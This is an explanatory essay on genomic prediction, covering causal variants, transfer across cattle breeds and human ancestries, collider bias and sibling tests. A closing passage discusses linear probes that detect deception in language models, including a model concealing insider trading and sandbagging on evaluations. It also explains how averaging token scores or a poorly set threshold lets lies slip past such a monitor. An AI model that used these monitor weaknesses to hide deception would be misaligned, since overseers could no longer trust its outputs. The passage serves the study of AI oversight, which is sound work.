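Knowing the causal variant can be valuable even if it doesn't make predictions more accurate. Gene editing is the clearest case, because an editor has to know exactly which DNA to change. Ben Zaabza and colleagues describe two variants that make cattle hornless, Celtic and Friesian. Celtic is a 202-letter change that replaces a short sequence, and Friesian duplicates about 80,000 letters. They have the same visible effect but would require very different edits.

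Editing *DGAT1* requires similar precision. K232A involves two adjacent DNA letters, which the Ensembl genome database lists as separate variants. According to *Evidence for and localization of proposed causative variants*, changing only one of them in the A version would produce threonine or glutamic acid at that position, and changing both would be necessary to produce lysine. Someone editing an embryo has to account for this, but a breeder who wants to predict milk fat can ignore it because cattle inherit the two letters together.

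Breeders also benefit from knowing which variant causes a recessive disease, which affects only animals that inherit two copies. Suppose 4% of cattle carry one copy of a variant that kills calves with two copies. If they mate at random, both parents will be carriers in 0.16% of matings, and a quarter of the resulting calves will die. That is one calf in 2,500, too few to have much effect on a bull's breeding value for calf survival. With a test for the variant, a breeder could keep using an excellent carrier bull but mate him only to cows that don't carry it, so that none of his calves would inherit two copies.

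## Carrying a prediction to another breed or ancestry

Holsteins and Jerseys share much shorter stretches of DNA than relatives within a breed do. Applying a predictor fitted on one breed to the other is therefore a harder test of whether the markers are close to the causes.

Kemper, Reich and colleagues (2015), in *Improved precision of QTL mapping using a nonlinear Bayesian method*, ran this test in Australia with 632,002 markers and reference populations of 11,527 Holsteins and 4,687 Jerseys. They predicted milk, fat and protein yields and fat and protein percentages for 262 younger Holstein bulls, 105 younger Jersey bulls and 361 Australian Reds, a third breed absent from every reference population. The accuracies below are correlations between predictions and records, averaged over the five traits.

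| Reference population | Predicted breed | GBLUP | BayesR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein | Holstein | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Jersey | Holstein | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Both | Holstein | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Jersey | Jersey | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Holstein | Jersey | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Both | Jersey | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Holstein | Australian Red | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Jersey | Australian Red | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Both | Australian Red | 0.25 | 0.30 |

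GBLUP lost more than half its accuracy in both directions. The loss was smaller for Jerseys, possibly because the Holstein reference population was more than twice as large. Pooling the breeds barely changed accuracy for Holsteins or Jerseys, which already had thousands of records. A later study of the same breeds, *On the use of whole-genome sequence data for across-breed genomic prediction*, also found that pooling raised GBLUP's accuracy by less than 0.04. Pooling helped slightly more for the Australian Reds, but their predictions remained poor.

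A predictor loses much less accuracy when moved to another country than when moved to another breed. Raymond, Bouwman and colleagues (2018), in *Utility of whole-genome sequence data for across-breed genomic prediction*, predicted the stature of 5,553 Dutch Holstein bulls, 957 New Zealand Holstein bulls and 595 New Zealand Jersey bulls. With an ordinary genotyping chip, predictions from one Holstein population to the other had accuracies of 0.42 and 0.52. Accuracies between breeds ranged from −0.04 to 0.13, even when both breeds were in New Zealand. The two Holstein populations were related, since some of the Dutch bulls had sons in New Zealand.

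### How a marker's effect changes sign

One cause of the loss is that breeds, like individual bulls, can pair the same marker and causal variant differently. Suppose that each copy of a favourable variant adds 100 kg of milk in both breeds, and that a nearby marker has the letter G or A. The marker itself does nothing. Out of 100 chromosomes in each breed, the combinations are:

| Combination on the chromosome | Breed 1 | Breed 2 |
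|---|---|---|
| G with the favourable variant | 40 | 10 |
| G with the unfavourable variant | 10 | 40 |
| A with the favourable variant | 10 | 40 |
| A with the unfavourable variant | 40 | 10 |

Each copy of the favourable causal variant adds 100 kg of milk in both breeds, and every allele has a frequency of one half in both. In breed 1, 80% of chromosomes with G have the favourable variant, compared with 20% of those with A, so a copy of G predicts 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 kg more milk than a copy of A. In breed 2 the percentages are reversed, so a copy of G predicts 60 kg less. A predictor fitted on breed 1 would rate a calf with two Gs 120 kg above a calf with two As, but in breed 2 the calf with two Gs is on average 120 kg worse.

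Such differences can arise when breeds descend from small groups of founders with different combinations. A complete reversal isn't necessary for a prediction to fail. If G and A were equally likely to accompany the favourable variant in breed 2, the marker would only add noise. In a real predictor, some markers keep their pairing while others lose or reverse it. (The weights of a deception probe could go wrong in the same way on a new kind of deception.)

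The example also shows how pooling breeds can help locate a causal variant. With equal numbers from the two breeds, G's estimated effect would be zero. The model would have to attribute the effect on milk yield to a marker that is paired with the causal variant in the same way in both breeds, and such a marker is likely to be closer to the variant. Kemper and colleagues proposed that this is why BayesR trained on both breeds predicted Australian Reds best, and they showed that the same model located several known genes more precisely.

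### Differences in frequencies and effects

Even a predictor that used the causal variants directly could lose accuracy in another breed, because the variants' frequencies differ between breeds. A variant with frequency p and effect a per copy contributes a genetic variance of 2p(1 − p)a². If the effect is 100 kg per copy, the variance is 5,000 kg² at a frequency of 50%, but only 392 kg² at 98%. A Holstein reference population might therefore provide a very good estimate of a variant's effect even though the variant hardly distinguishes one Jersey from another. A variant that is common in Jerseys may also be so rare in Holsteins that their records provide almost no information about its effect.

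In the extreme case, the variant doesn't exist in one of the breeds. If a mutation arose in Jerseys after the breeds separated and never spread to Holsteins, Holstein records couldn't help predict its effect in Jerseys.

The effects themselves can also differ. A variant that raises yield on a rich diet may raise it less on pasture, or its effect may depend on other genes. An additive effect can also change just because the allele's frequency differs, even if the biology is the same. Suppose a favourable allele is recessive, so that only animals with two copies benefit. Replacing one unfavourable copy helps only if the animal's other copy is already favourable, so the allele's average effect is nine times as large in a breed where its frequency is 90% as in one where it is 10%.

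Raymond and colleagues list all these causes, but one cannot tell from their accuracies how much each contributes. They note that differences in the causal effects set an upper limit on accuracy. If the true effects in two breeds had a correlation of 0.5 and allele frequencies were equal, even perfect estimates from one breed would give an accuracy of about 0.5 in the other.

### Unrelated people from the same population

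In humans, GBLUP can lose most of its accuracy even when ancestry doesn't change. In *Prediction of Complex Human Traits Using the Genomic Best Linear Unbiased Predictor* (2013), de los Campos, Vazquez and colleagues compared 5,800 people from the Framingham Heart Study, which includes many relatives, with 5,800 nominally unrelated people of European ancestry. They used the real genotypes to simulate a trait with 5,000 causal variants and a heritability of 0.8, then fitted GBLUP on 5,300 people from each group. The table shows R² in the remaining 500 from each group.

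| Similarity calculated from | Families | Unrelated people |
|---|---|---|
| Causal variants | 0.545 | 0.517 |
| 300,000 other markers | 0.263 | 0.071 |
| Pedigree | 0.223 | Not applicable |

GBLUP worked almost as well among unrelated people as in families when it measured similarity at the causal variants. With other markers, R² fell by 86% among unrelated people. Relatives have similar DNA across the whole genome, so it matters little which positions are compared. But two unrelated people who are slightly more similar than average at the markers may be no more similar at the causal variants.

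The researchers measured this with b, the slope from regressing similarity at the markers on similarity at the causal variants. It was 0.99 for relatives and about 0.13 for unrelated people. A GBLUP prediction is a weighted sum of similarities, so if each similarity is b times its correct value plus noise, the prediction is also b times its correct value plus noise. It misses a fraction 1 − b of the signal, and the squared error rises by at least (1 − b)² times the signal's variance. Therefore

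R² with markers ≤ R² with causal variants × [1 − (1 − b)²]

With b at 0.13, the loss is at least 76%, slightly less than the 86% in the simulation.

For human height, the researchers inferred that R² among such people could not exceed about 0.16 however many records GBLUP had. This ceiling now looks too low for genomic prediction in general. According to the essay *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, height is among a handful of traits for which scores from about 269,000 White British people have an R² above 0.20. The derivation assumes that the weights on the records come from similarity at the causal variants, so it leaves out any compensation a model can learn by calculating those weights from markers too.

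The contrast between families and unrelated people also appeared in real height data. GBLUP had an R² of 0.281 in the Framingham families and 0.031 among the unrelated people. The pedigree alone gave 0.284 in the families, so the markers did not improve the prediction there.

### Polygenic scores in other ancestry groups

*Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* also reviews the use of polygenic scores across ancestries. It cites Ding and colleagues (2023), who found that a score's accuracy declines roughly in proportion to genetic distance from the people on whom it was fitted. One reason, again, is that the pairing of markers and causal variants differs between populations.

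Genetic distance doesn't explain every loss of accuracy. The essay reports results from Privé and colleagues (2022), who fitted scores on White British people. Their score for educational attainment had an R² of 3.0% in other British people, 1.6% in people from Poland, 0.2% in people from China and about zero in people from Nigeria. For IQ test results, the R² was 2.6% in British people and 0.5% or 0.6% in each of the other three groups. People from Poland are genetically much closer to the British than people from China or Nigeria are, but the score predicted their IQ test results no better.

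The essay's explanation is that these scores partly reflect family circumstances, which can be correlated with markers in one country but not in another. In a separate study of education, adding the parents' schooling to the model reduced the genetic score's accuracy from 12% to 5%. Such a score resembles a cattle marker that indicates membership of a successful bull's family.

Momin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ancestry Polygenic Prediction*, tested whether a better statistical method could prevent the loss of accuracy. They fitted seven methods to data from up to 258,792 White British people and predicted five traits in 26,457 other Europeans, 6,199 South Asians and 6,179 Africans, all from the UK Biobank. None of the methods eliminated the loss.

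The best method depended on the trait. For height and body mass index, which very many variants influence, GBLUP and PRS-CSx, a Bayesian method that models linkage disequilibrium in each population, did best. For cholesterol, which depends more on a few large effects, PRSice, which selects markers by the strength of their association, and PolyPred, which estimates which variants are causal, usually did best. With the larger sample, PRS-CSx did as well as these two.

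Accuracy fell more for height than for cholesterol between other Europeans and South Asians, with almost no difference for HDL cholesterol. Large effects may transfer better, but Momin and colleagues caution that accuracy within Europe also differed between traits, which matters because a score with lower initial accuracy has less to lose.

### Frost resistance in white lupin

White lupin, a protein crop, seems to be an exception. Franguelli, Cavalli and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Variation and Genome-Enabled Prediction of White Lupin Frost Resistance*, froze young plants at −11 °C and recorded how many died. One population had 144 plant types from landraces (traditional local varieties) and commercial cultivars, and the other had 144 breeding lines from 16 crosses. The numbers below are correlations between predicted and observed mortality.

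| Fitted on | Tested on landraces and cultivars | Tested on breeding lines |
|---|---|---|
| Landraces and cultivars | 0.414 | 0.393 |
| Breeding lines | 0.255 | 0.672 |

The landrace and cultivar model did almost as well on the breeding lines as in its own population. Franguelli and colleagues attribute this to the wide genetic variation in that population and to the many genes with small effects on frost resistance. Associations between markers also fade over shorter distances in the landraces and cultivars, so the useful markers are probably closer to the causal variants.

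But the breeding lines were easier to predict. A model fitted on them reached 0.672, and the transferred model was 42% less accurate than that. In the other direction, the breeding-line model reached 0.255, 38% below the local model's 0.414. Relative to the best local model, the broader population's model therefore transferred no better than the narrower one's.

Kinship may account for part of the 0.393. Each breeding line had one of four landraces as a parent, and the landrace and cultivar population included a plant from each of the four. Offspring of the most resistant landrace had the lowest average mortality (49%), and offspring of the most susceptible had the highest (77%). A model that only distinguished lines by their landrace parent could therefore predict some of the differences. The correlations cover all 144 lines together, so they don't show how well the model ranked lines within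 a cross. Removing the four parents from the reference population and testing within crosses would show how accurate the model is without this advantage. Franguelli and colleagues recommend transferring a model only when breeders cannot afford to develop one for their own lines.

### Whether causal variants transfer better

In the two-breed example, a predictor that used the favourable variant itself would correctly add 100 kg per copy in both breeds. De los Campos and colleagues' simulation shows how valuable knowing the causal variants can be without relatives, but they knew all 5,000 because they had chosen them. With real traits, researchers have to use likely candidates.

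Raymond and colleagues took candidate markers from an earlier study of stature in 58,265 cattle of eight breeds. They selected the marker with the strongest association in each of 133 regions of the genome and fitted GBLUP on those markers alone.

| Reference population | Predicted population | 48,912 chip markers | 14.3 million sequence variants | 133 selected markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Holstein | New Zealand Jersey | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
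| New Zealand Jersey | Dutch Holstein | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| New Zealand Holstein | New Zealand Jersey | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| New Zealand Jersey | New Zealand Holstein | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| New Zealand Holstein | Dutch Holstein | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Dutch Holstein | New Zealand Holstein | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Even the sequence data did not improve predictions between breeds. GBLUP spreads each causal variant's effect over all the markers correlated with it, and many of those correlations don't hold in the other breed. Adding the 133 markers to the chip didn't help either, because GBLUP treated them like the other 48,912. Predictions improved when the 133 markers were used without the others.

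The selected markers recovered part of the loss. For Dutch Holsteins, replacing a New Zealand Holstein reference population with a Jersey one reduced accuracy from 0.42 to 0.05, and the 133 markers raised it to 0.18, recovering about a third of the loss. For New Zealand Holsteins they recovered just over half, though that comparison is less fair because the Dutch reference population was nine times the size of the Jersey one. They recovered none of the loss for Jerseys predicted from New Zealand Holsteins.

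These results are only indirect evidence for causal variants. The Dutch bulls were part of the earlier study, so their records helped select the markers later used to make predictions for them. The results for the New Zealand bulls are more convincing because those bulls were not in that study. Even so, an analysis of eight breeds favours markers that have the same association in several breeds, and a marker with no effect of its own could meet that condition if it were consistently paired with a causal variant.

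BayesR selects important markers from the reference records. When predicting Holsteins from Jersey records, it raised accuracy for all five traits, with the largest gain for fat percentage, from 0.15 to 0.48. When predicting Jerseys from Holstein records, it raised accuracy for fat percentage from 0.20 to 0.33, but the average for the other four traits fell from 0.28 to 0.27. Large-effect variants, such as those in *DGAT1*, probably explain the gains for fat percentage.

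In humans, knowing where the causal variants are likely to be also improves prediction more among unrelated people than within families. De los Campos and colleagues weighted each marker by its association with height in a study of about 133,000 people. This raised R² from 0.031 to 0.086 among unrelated people, but only from 0.281 to 0.311 in the Framingham families.

Momin and colleagues tried a simpler filter. They kept only the markers whose estimated effects had the same direction in British and Japanese data. These were 55% of the markers for body mass index and 52% for cholesterol, compared with the 50% expected if the directions were random. Most markers have effects too small for their direction to be estimated reliably, so these figures don't mean that nearly half of the true effects reverse.

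Across the five traits, the filter raised R² by about 0.004 in South Asians and Africans and lowered it by about 0.0045 in other Europeans. The discarded markers were probably still correlated with causal variants in Europeans, so they remained useful there.

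## When the better predictor selects the wrong animals

Breeders usually choose between prediction models by cross-validation. They fit each model on some of the animals and keep the model that best predicts the records of the rest. In *The causal meaning of genomic predictors* (2014), Valente, Morota and colleagues argue that this can lead breeders to the wrong model, because choosing parents is a different task from predicting records.

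A breeder who picks one bull over another changes the DNA of the next generation, which improves the trait only if genotype has a causal effect on it. Suppose a disease isn't heritable, but relatives live in the same barns and catch it from each other. Markers show which animals are related, so GBLUP would predict the disease. Breeding only from animals with low predicted risk would leave the next generation just as sick, unless the barns changed.

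Valente and colleagues simulated animals with four chromosomes, 60 causal variants and 320 markers, and analysed records from 2,000 of them. In each of four scenarios, they estimated the marker effects with and without an additional variable (a covariate) and compared the two models by cross-validation. Because the data were simulated, they could also check the predictions against the true genetic effects.

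### Correcting a trait for its consequence

In the first scenario, trait 1 isn't heritable, but it affects trait 2, which is. Trait 1 could be a disease and trait 2 milk yield. A breeder who wants healthier cows might "correct" the disease records for milk yield by including yield as a covariate.

The corrected model predicted the disease more accurately in cross-validation, and its marker effects explained a reasonable share of the variation, so the disease looked heritable. The model without milk yield correctly showed almost no genetic signal.

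To see where the false signal comes from, suppose half the cows in a small herd have good genes for milk and half have poor ones. Half of each group has the disease, which lowers a cow's milk yield by 1,000 kg.

| Genes for milk | Yield if healthy | Yield if sick |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 9,000 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Poor | 8,000 kg | 7,000 kg |

Genes alone don't predict the disease, since half the cows in each row are sick. But among the cows that give 8,000 kg, every cow with good genes is sick and every cow with poor genes is healthy, because a cow with good genes would give more milk if she were healthy. Markers for milk therefore help predict the disease once yield is included in the model.

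Statisticians call this conditioning on a common consequence, or "collider". Genes and disease both affect yield, so comparing cows with the same yield creates an association between genes and disease that doesn't exist in the whole herd. Cross-validation can't detect the mistake because the held-out cows have yield records too, and the same association appears among them.

In this herd, the corrected model would rate good milk genes as a risk for disease. A breeder who selected against that risk would keep the cows with poor milk genes. Half of their daughters would still be sick, and the average yield would fall from 8,000 to 7,500 kg.

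### A heritable disease

In the second scenario, the disease is heritable as well. The corrected model again predicted the records better in cross-validation, but the uncorrected model's genomic predictions correlated more strongly with the true genetic effects on the disease.

A simplified version of this scenario shows how large the difference can be. Let u₁ be a cow's genetic liability to the disease and u₂ her genetic merit for milk before the disease takes its toll:

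liability = u₁ + e₁

milk = u₂ − liability + e₂

Suppose that u₁, u₂, e₁ and e₂ are independent, each with a variance of 1, and that there are enough records to estimate every coefficient exactly. Without milk as a covariate, the best prediction of liability is u₁. With milk, it is

0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ − 0.5 × milk

| Model | Correlation of the full prediction with liability | Correlation of the genomic part with u₁ |
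|---|---|---|
| Without milk | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| With milk | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The model with milk predicts better in cross-validation, but its genomic part, 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂, mixes liability to disease with merit for milk. Response to selection is proportional to the correlation in the last column, so a breeder who used this model would get only 71% of the possible reduction in liability. The breeder would also lose the extra milk that healthier cows should give, because selecting against the mixture lowers u₁ and u₂ equally.

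In this example, the contaminated predictor is still useful for selection, although it is worse than the alternative that cross-validation would reject. The example therefore supports a weaker claim than that of Valente and colleagues, who hold that a genomic predictor is useful for selection only if it separates the causal effect from other associations.

### The farm and the semen

Covariates can also remove part of the effect that a breeder wants. In the third scenario, the breeder selects for trait 2, milk yield in the running example, and includes trait 1 as a covariate. Some genes affect trait 2 only through trait 1, and correcting for trait 1 hides their contribution. The corrected model still did better in cross-validation. Its genomic predictions also varied more, which some analysts take as a sign that a model has captured more of the true genetic variance. Here they varied more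 because the correction removed the genetic effects that act through trait 1, which had partly cancelled the direct effects on trait 2.

In the fourth scenario, leaving out the covariate is the mistake. Among four farms, the best-managed ones tend to buy semen from bulls that excel at another trait, and the genes for that trait tend to be bad for the trait of interest. These farms therefore have the genetically worst animals, but good management hides this. A model that ignored the farms attributed the effect of management to the animals' genes. Its predictions were negatively correlated with the true genetic effects, so selecting on them would have made the trait worse.

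The usual checks gave conflicting results here. The model that included farms predicted whole records better, but the model that left them out was much better at predicting what remained of each record after subtracting the covariates' contribution. Breeders might reasonably prefer the second check, since a breeding value is also a deviation from covariate effects.

Routine evaluations already model herd and season, as BLUP has done since Henderson. This addresses the fourth scenario, where Valente and colleagues recommend including the farm, but not the first three, where adding a covariate causes the problem. A calf's DNA affects its later milk yield but not the quality of the farm it is born on. Valente and colleagues give examples of correcting for traits that the animal's own DNA affects, such as adjusting somatic cell score (an indicator of udder infection) for milk production, or age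 at first calving for body weight.

They propose choosing covariates by the back-door criterion, a rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. Applied to breeding, it has two parts:

- Leave out anything that the animal's genotype affects.
- Include enough other variables to block every non-causal route between genotype and trait, such as the route through the farm.

Breeders can often apply the first part with little knowledge. They only have to accept that milk yield is heritable, and don't need to know whether the disease lowers yield or high yield causes the disease. The second part can require more knowledge. For example, a herd effect doesn't correct for a farmer giving the best feed to the daughters of expensive bulls, because the treatment then differs within the herd.

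A rule against heritable covariates doesn't settle every case. Piglets from large litters may weigh less at weaning, and the sow passes on to her piglets some of the genes that affect litter size. Including litter size as a covariate removes a non-causal association between a piglet's genotype and its weight. It also hides the effect that the same genes will have on future litters when the piglet's daughters become mothers. Whether to include litter size therefore depends on which effect the evaluation is meant to estimate.

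The records can cause the same bias. If farmers cull low-yielding cows before anyone records the disease, the remaining cows have been selected by yield, whatever the model includes. Breeders can at least avoid the covariate by modelling the disease and milk yield jointly, with a genetic value for each. Runcie and Cheng, in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Cross Validation with Multi-trait Genomic Prediction Methods*, note that such models can increase both accuracy and gain from selection but are prone to overfitting.

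Human geneticists face this problem too. *Gene-environment dependencies lead to collider bias in models with polygenic scores* shows that adding a covariate that a person's genes influence can create spurious associations and exaggerate how much variation a model explains.

Valente and colleagues built the scenarios as counterexamples, so the results show that cross-validation can pick the worse model but don't measure how often this happens in real evaluations. In the journal version, *The Causal Meaning of Genomic Predictors* (2015), they conclude that breeders should aim first to identify causal genetic effects, even if the resulting model does worse in cross-validation.

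### A causal effect without a mechanism

In Pearl's notation, ordinary prediction estimates E[y | G], the expected trait of an animal observed to have genotype G. Selection requires E[y | do(G)], the expected trait if someone gave the animal that genotype. Neither expression includes the steps between DNA and trait, so breeders did not need to revise their breeding values when the explanation of *DGAT1* changed.

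The marker doesn't have to cause anything either, because a breeder who selects a bull usually passes on the causal variant along with it.

Even a prediction from the wrong chromosome can meet this requirement. In Habier and colleagues' kinship-only simulation, calves from families with favourable marker predictions tended to carry better genes, so choosing them as parents would have improved the next generation. In the shared-barn example, family resemblance would predict equally well, but selecting on it would not improve the next generation.

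Genetics makes it unusually easy to learn about effects without learning mechanisms, for two reasons.

The first is timing. If a hormone level and fertility are correlated, either could be affecting the other, but an animal's DNA is fixed at conception, so its milk yield can't have changed its genotype. A correlation between genotype and yield could still come from a common cause, such as the farm that bought the semen, or from bias due to badly chosen covariates or records.

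The second is random inheritance. A bull with two different alleles at some position passes on either one with a probability of one half, regardless of the calf's future farm or feed. This is close to a trial that assigns a treatment by tossing a coin. *Identifying Causal Genotype–Phenotype Relationships for Population‐Sampled Parent–Child Trios* uses the same idea to define the causal effect of an allele that a parent transmits: the average difference between a child's trait with the allele and the same child's trait without it. (Researchers get no such natural experiment with a language model and have to intervene on its activations.)

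The coin toss decides what a calf inherits from its parents but not who the parents are, so differences between families can still reflect their farms. Neighbouring variants are inherited together, so the effect can be traced to a stretch of DNA but not to a single letter. The coin toss also doesn't prevent the mistake in the first scenario, because that bias arises after the genes have acted, when the analyst compares cows with the same yield.

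### Comparing full siblings

Full siblings have the same parents and, in people, usually the same home. Their genetic differences come from random inheritance, so a score that predicts which sibling has more of a trait is likely to reflect causal effects.

*Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* reports such a test for human polygenic scores, with more than 21,000 sibling pairs for each of the two traits below. The researchers correlated siblings' differences in score with their differences in the trait, then did the same for randomly matched pairs of people.

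| Trait | Random pairs | Siblings | Lowest value expected among siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.345 | 0.271 | 0.24 |
| Educational attainment | 0.256 | 0.089 | 0.18 |

The last column is a calculation. Siblings share half their DNA on average, so their scores differ less than those of random pairs, and the correlation should fall even if the score reflects only causal effects. If parents mate at random with respect to the trait, the variance of the score differences halves. The correlation should then be at least √0.5, or 0.71, times its value in random pairs. It would be higher the more siblings resemble each other in the trait.

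Body mass index passes this test. Educational attainment reaches only about half the minimum. People tend to have children with partners of similar education, which lowers the expected value somewhat, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

A second comparison uses regression slopes, which don't shrink just because siblings have more similar scores. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* reports that associations were 49% weaker within families for GCSE grades (from English school exams) and 48% weaker for IQ. For height they were 12% weaker, which was not statistically significant. A likely explanation is that these scores, as in the comparisons across ancestries, partly reflect family circumstances, which siblings share.

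Siblings can also influence each other. *Evaluating indirect genetic effects of siblings using singletons* reports that a score's association with educational attainment was 12% larger in people with siblings than in only children, but found no such difference for height. If one sibling's genes affect the other's schooling, comparing siblings does not fully isolate the effect of a person's own genes.

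Breeders have to interpret this test more carefully, because a predictor can fail it and still be useful. Kinship can't rank full siblings, even if their family's genes really are better. Success within families is good evidence of a causal effect, but a predictor could fail there because it tracks either a shared environment or real genetic differences between families. Records of full brothers' daughters across many herds would help separate these explanations, because a shared barn couldn't then account for the family's advantage.

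### Response to selection

The most direct test is to select animals and see whether their offspring improve. If a breeder chooses bulls whose breeding values for milk are 400 kg above those of the alternatives, their daughters should give 200 kg more. If the predictions reflect only a shared environment, the gain should be zero.

The reported rate of genetic gain in American dairy cattle doubled after genomic selection began. According to *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds*, which reviews the American experience, the average interval between fathers and daughters fell from about four years to almost 2.5. A shorter interval speeds up progress only if the predictions identify animals with better genes, so rapid gain would be evidence for a causal reading of the predictions.

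However, breeders usually calculate a genetic trend by averaging estimated breeding values by year of birth, so the trend depends on the same kind of model it is supposed to test. *Opinionated Views on Genome-Assisted Inference and Prediction During a Pandemic* (Gianola, 2021), by one of Valente's co-authors, calls the response in dairy cattle spectacular, "at least as suggested by genome-based estimates of genetic change". That qualification matters, for example, in the herd with the non-heritable disease. Selection on the corrected model would lower the predicted genetic risk in every generation, so the trend would show steady progress even though half the cows were still sick.

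French data have the same limitation but show how the gains arise. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared bulls born before and after genomic selection began.

| Breed | Increase in annual genetic gain | Generation interval divided by | Implied change in gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 50% | 1.7 | −12% |
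| Normande | 71% | 1.9 | −10% |
| Holstein | 33% | 2.0 | −34% |

The last column divides the new annual gain by the increase in speed. This rough guide suggests that French breeders gained less per generation but more per year, because they bred sooner.

The cows' actual yields would be independent of the model, but yields also rise with better feed and management. Breeders can separate the effect of selection from these by keeping an unselected line in the same barns as the selected one. If the difference between the lines then changes by more than chance would explain, the change is a response to selection.

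The Holstein tests come close to such an experiment. Choosing a bull means breeding daughters from him, and artificial insemination had spread the daughters in those tests across many herds. A predictor that mostly reflected the environments of the bulls' relatives would probably not have predicted the daughters' performance so well.

Testing on offspring doesn't remove the need to choose covariates carefully. Valente and colleagues describe a model that predicts a non-heritable trait in a bull's offspring, corrected for a heritable trait that the non-heritable one affects. The bull's genotype would help predict the corrected records, even though choosing a different bull wouldn't change the non-heritable trait itself.

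## A linear probe for deception and its later tests

Researchers test deception probes on replies already labelled honest or deceptive, because they have no equivalent of the daughters' records used to test breeding values. Much of this work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They fitted it on simple factual statements and found that it could also detect when Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, was concealing insider trading.

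### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model is given either the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or a version that asks for a deceptive person instead. After each instruction, the researchers insert the same statement as the model's reply, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, so the model processes the statement but doesn't write it. Because the statement is identical in both versions, any difference in the activations comes from the instruction.

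The researchers record the activations at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word). They leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. Every remaining token becomes a training example, and logistic regression finds the weights that best separate the two instructions.

The labels therefore record which instruction the model received, and the model did not choose to lie in any of the training replies. The method works only if an instruction to deceive affects the activations in much the same way as a situation that gives the model its own reason to deceive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also fitted a probe on short role-play stories in which a character has a motive to lie or to tell the truth.

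### From token scores to an alarm

The probe gives every token a score, and a monitor needs one score for the whole reply. In their version, Natarajan and colleagues take the mean. For a reply with T tokens, this is

S = (1/T) Σ(w·hₜ + b) = w·h̄ + b

where h̄ is the average of the activations, so averaging the scores is the same as scoring the average. A short lie in a long reply can disappear this way. If 95 tokens score −1 and a five-token lie scores 10, the mean is −0.45, which is on the honest side of zero.

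Researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest replies above deceptive ones. The 2025 probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in tests that included insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation). *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites a figure of 0.999.

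The probe also flagged some completely honest replies. Natarajan and colleagues list spurious correlations and errors in combining the token scores as faults. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) note in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider the probe robust enough to be a defence on its own. Developers mostly use such probes as a filter that needs little compute and triggers a classifier that needs more.

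Unlike computing AUROC, using the probe as an alarm requires choosing a threshold. A common choice is to run the probe on ordinary chat and set the threshold so that it flags 1% of those replies. This assumes that honest replies in other settings score similarly to ordinary chat replies. If all the replies in a new setting score below the threshold, the alarm will miss every lie, even if the probe ranks every lie above every honest reply.

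### What a control task can rule out

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, even if the model doesn't represent the property being probed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task. They trained probes on the language model ELMo to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

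They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on real labels, but the large neural network did almost as well on random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The control also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

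*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe. A probe can memorise a word's random label only if the activations identify the word. The paper's method, which reads out properties through prompts, scored 74% on a control task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

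For deception, control tasks have a more basic limitation, which is that a probe can be highly selective without detecting deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But if every deceptive training example were also a role-play, as in the earlier two-marker example, a probe that detected only role-play would have the highest possible selectivity. It would score perfectly on the real labels but no better than chance on random labels, because it couldn't have memorised the labels of new test replies.

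A more useful control holds the suspected correlate fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and fitted control probes to the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. A deception probe could be tested the same way, by shuffling labels among replies that share an instruction, a style or a wording.

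### Which instruction, and which kind of deception

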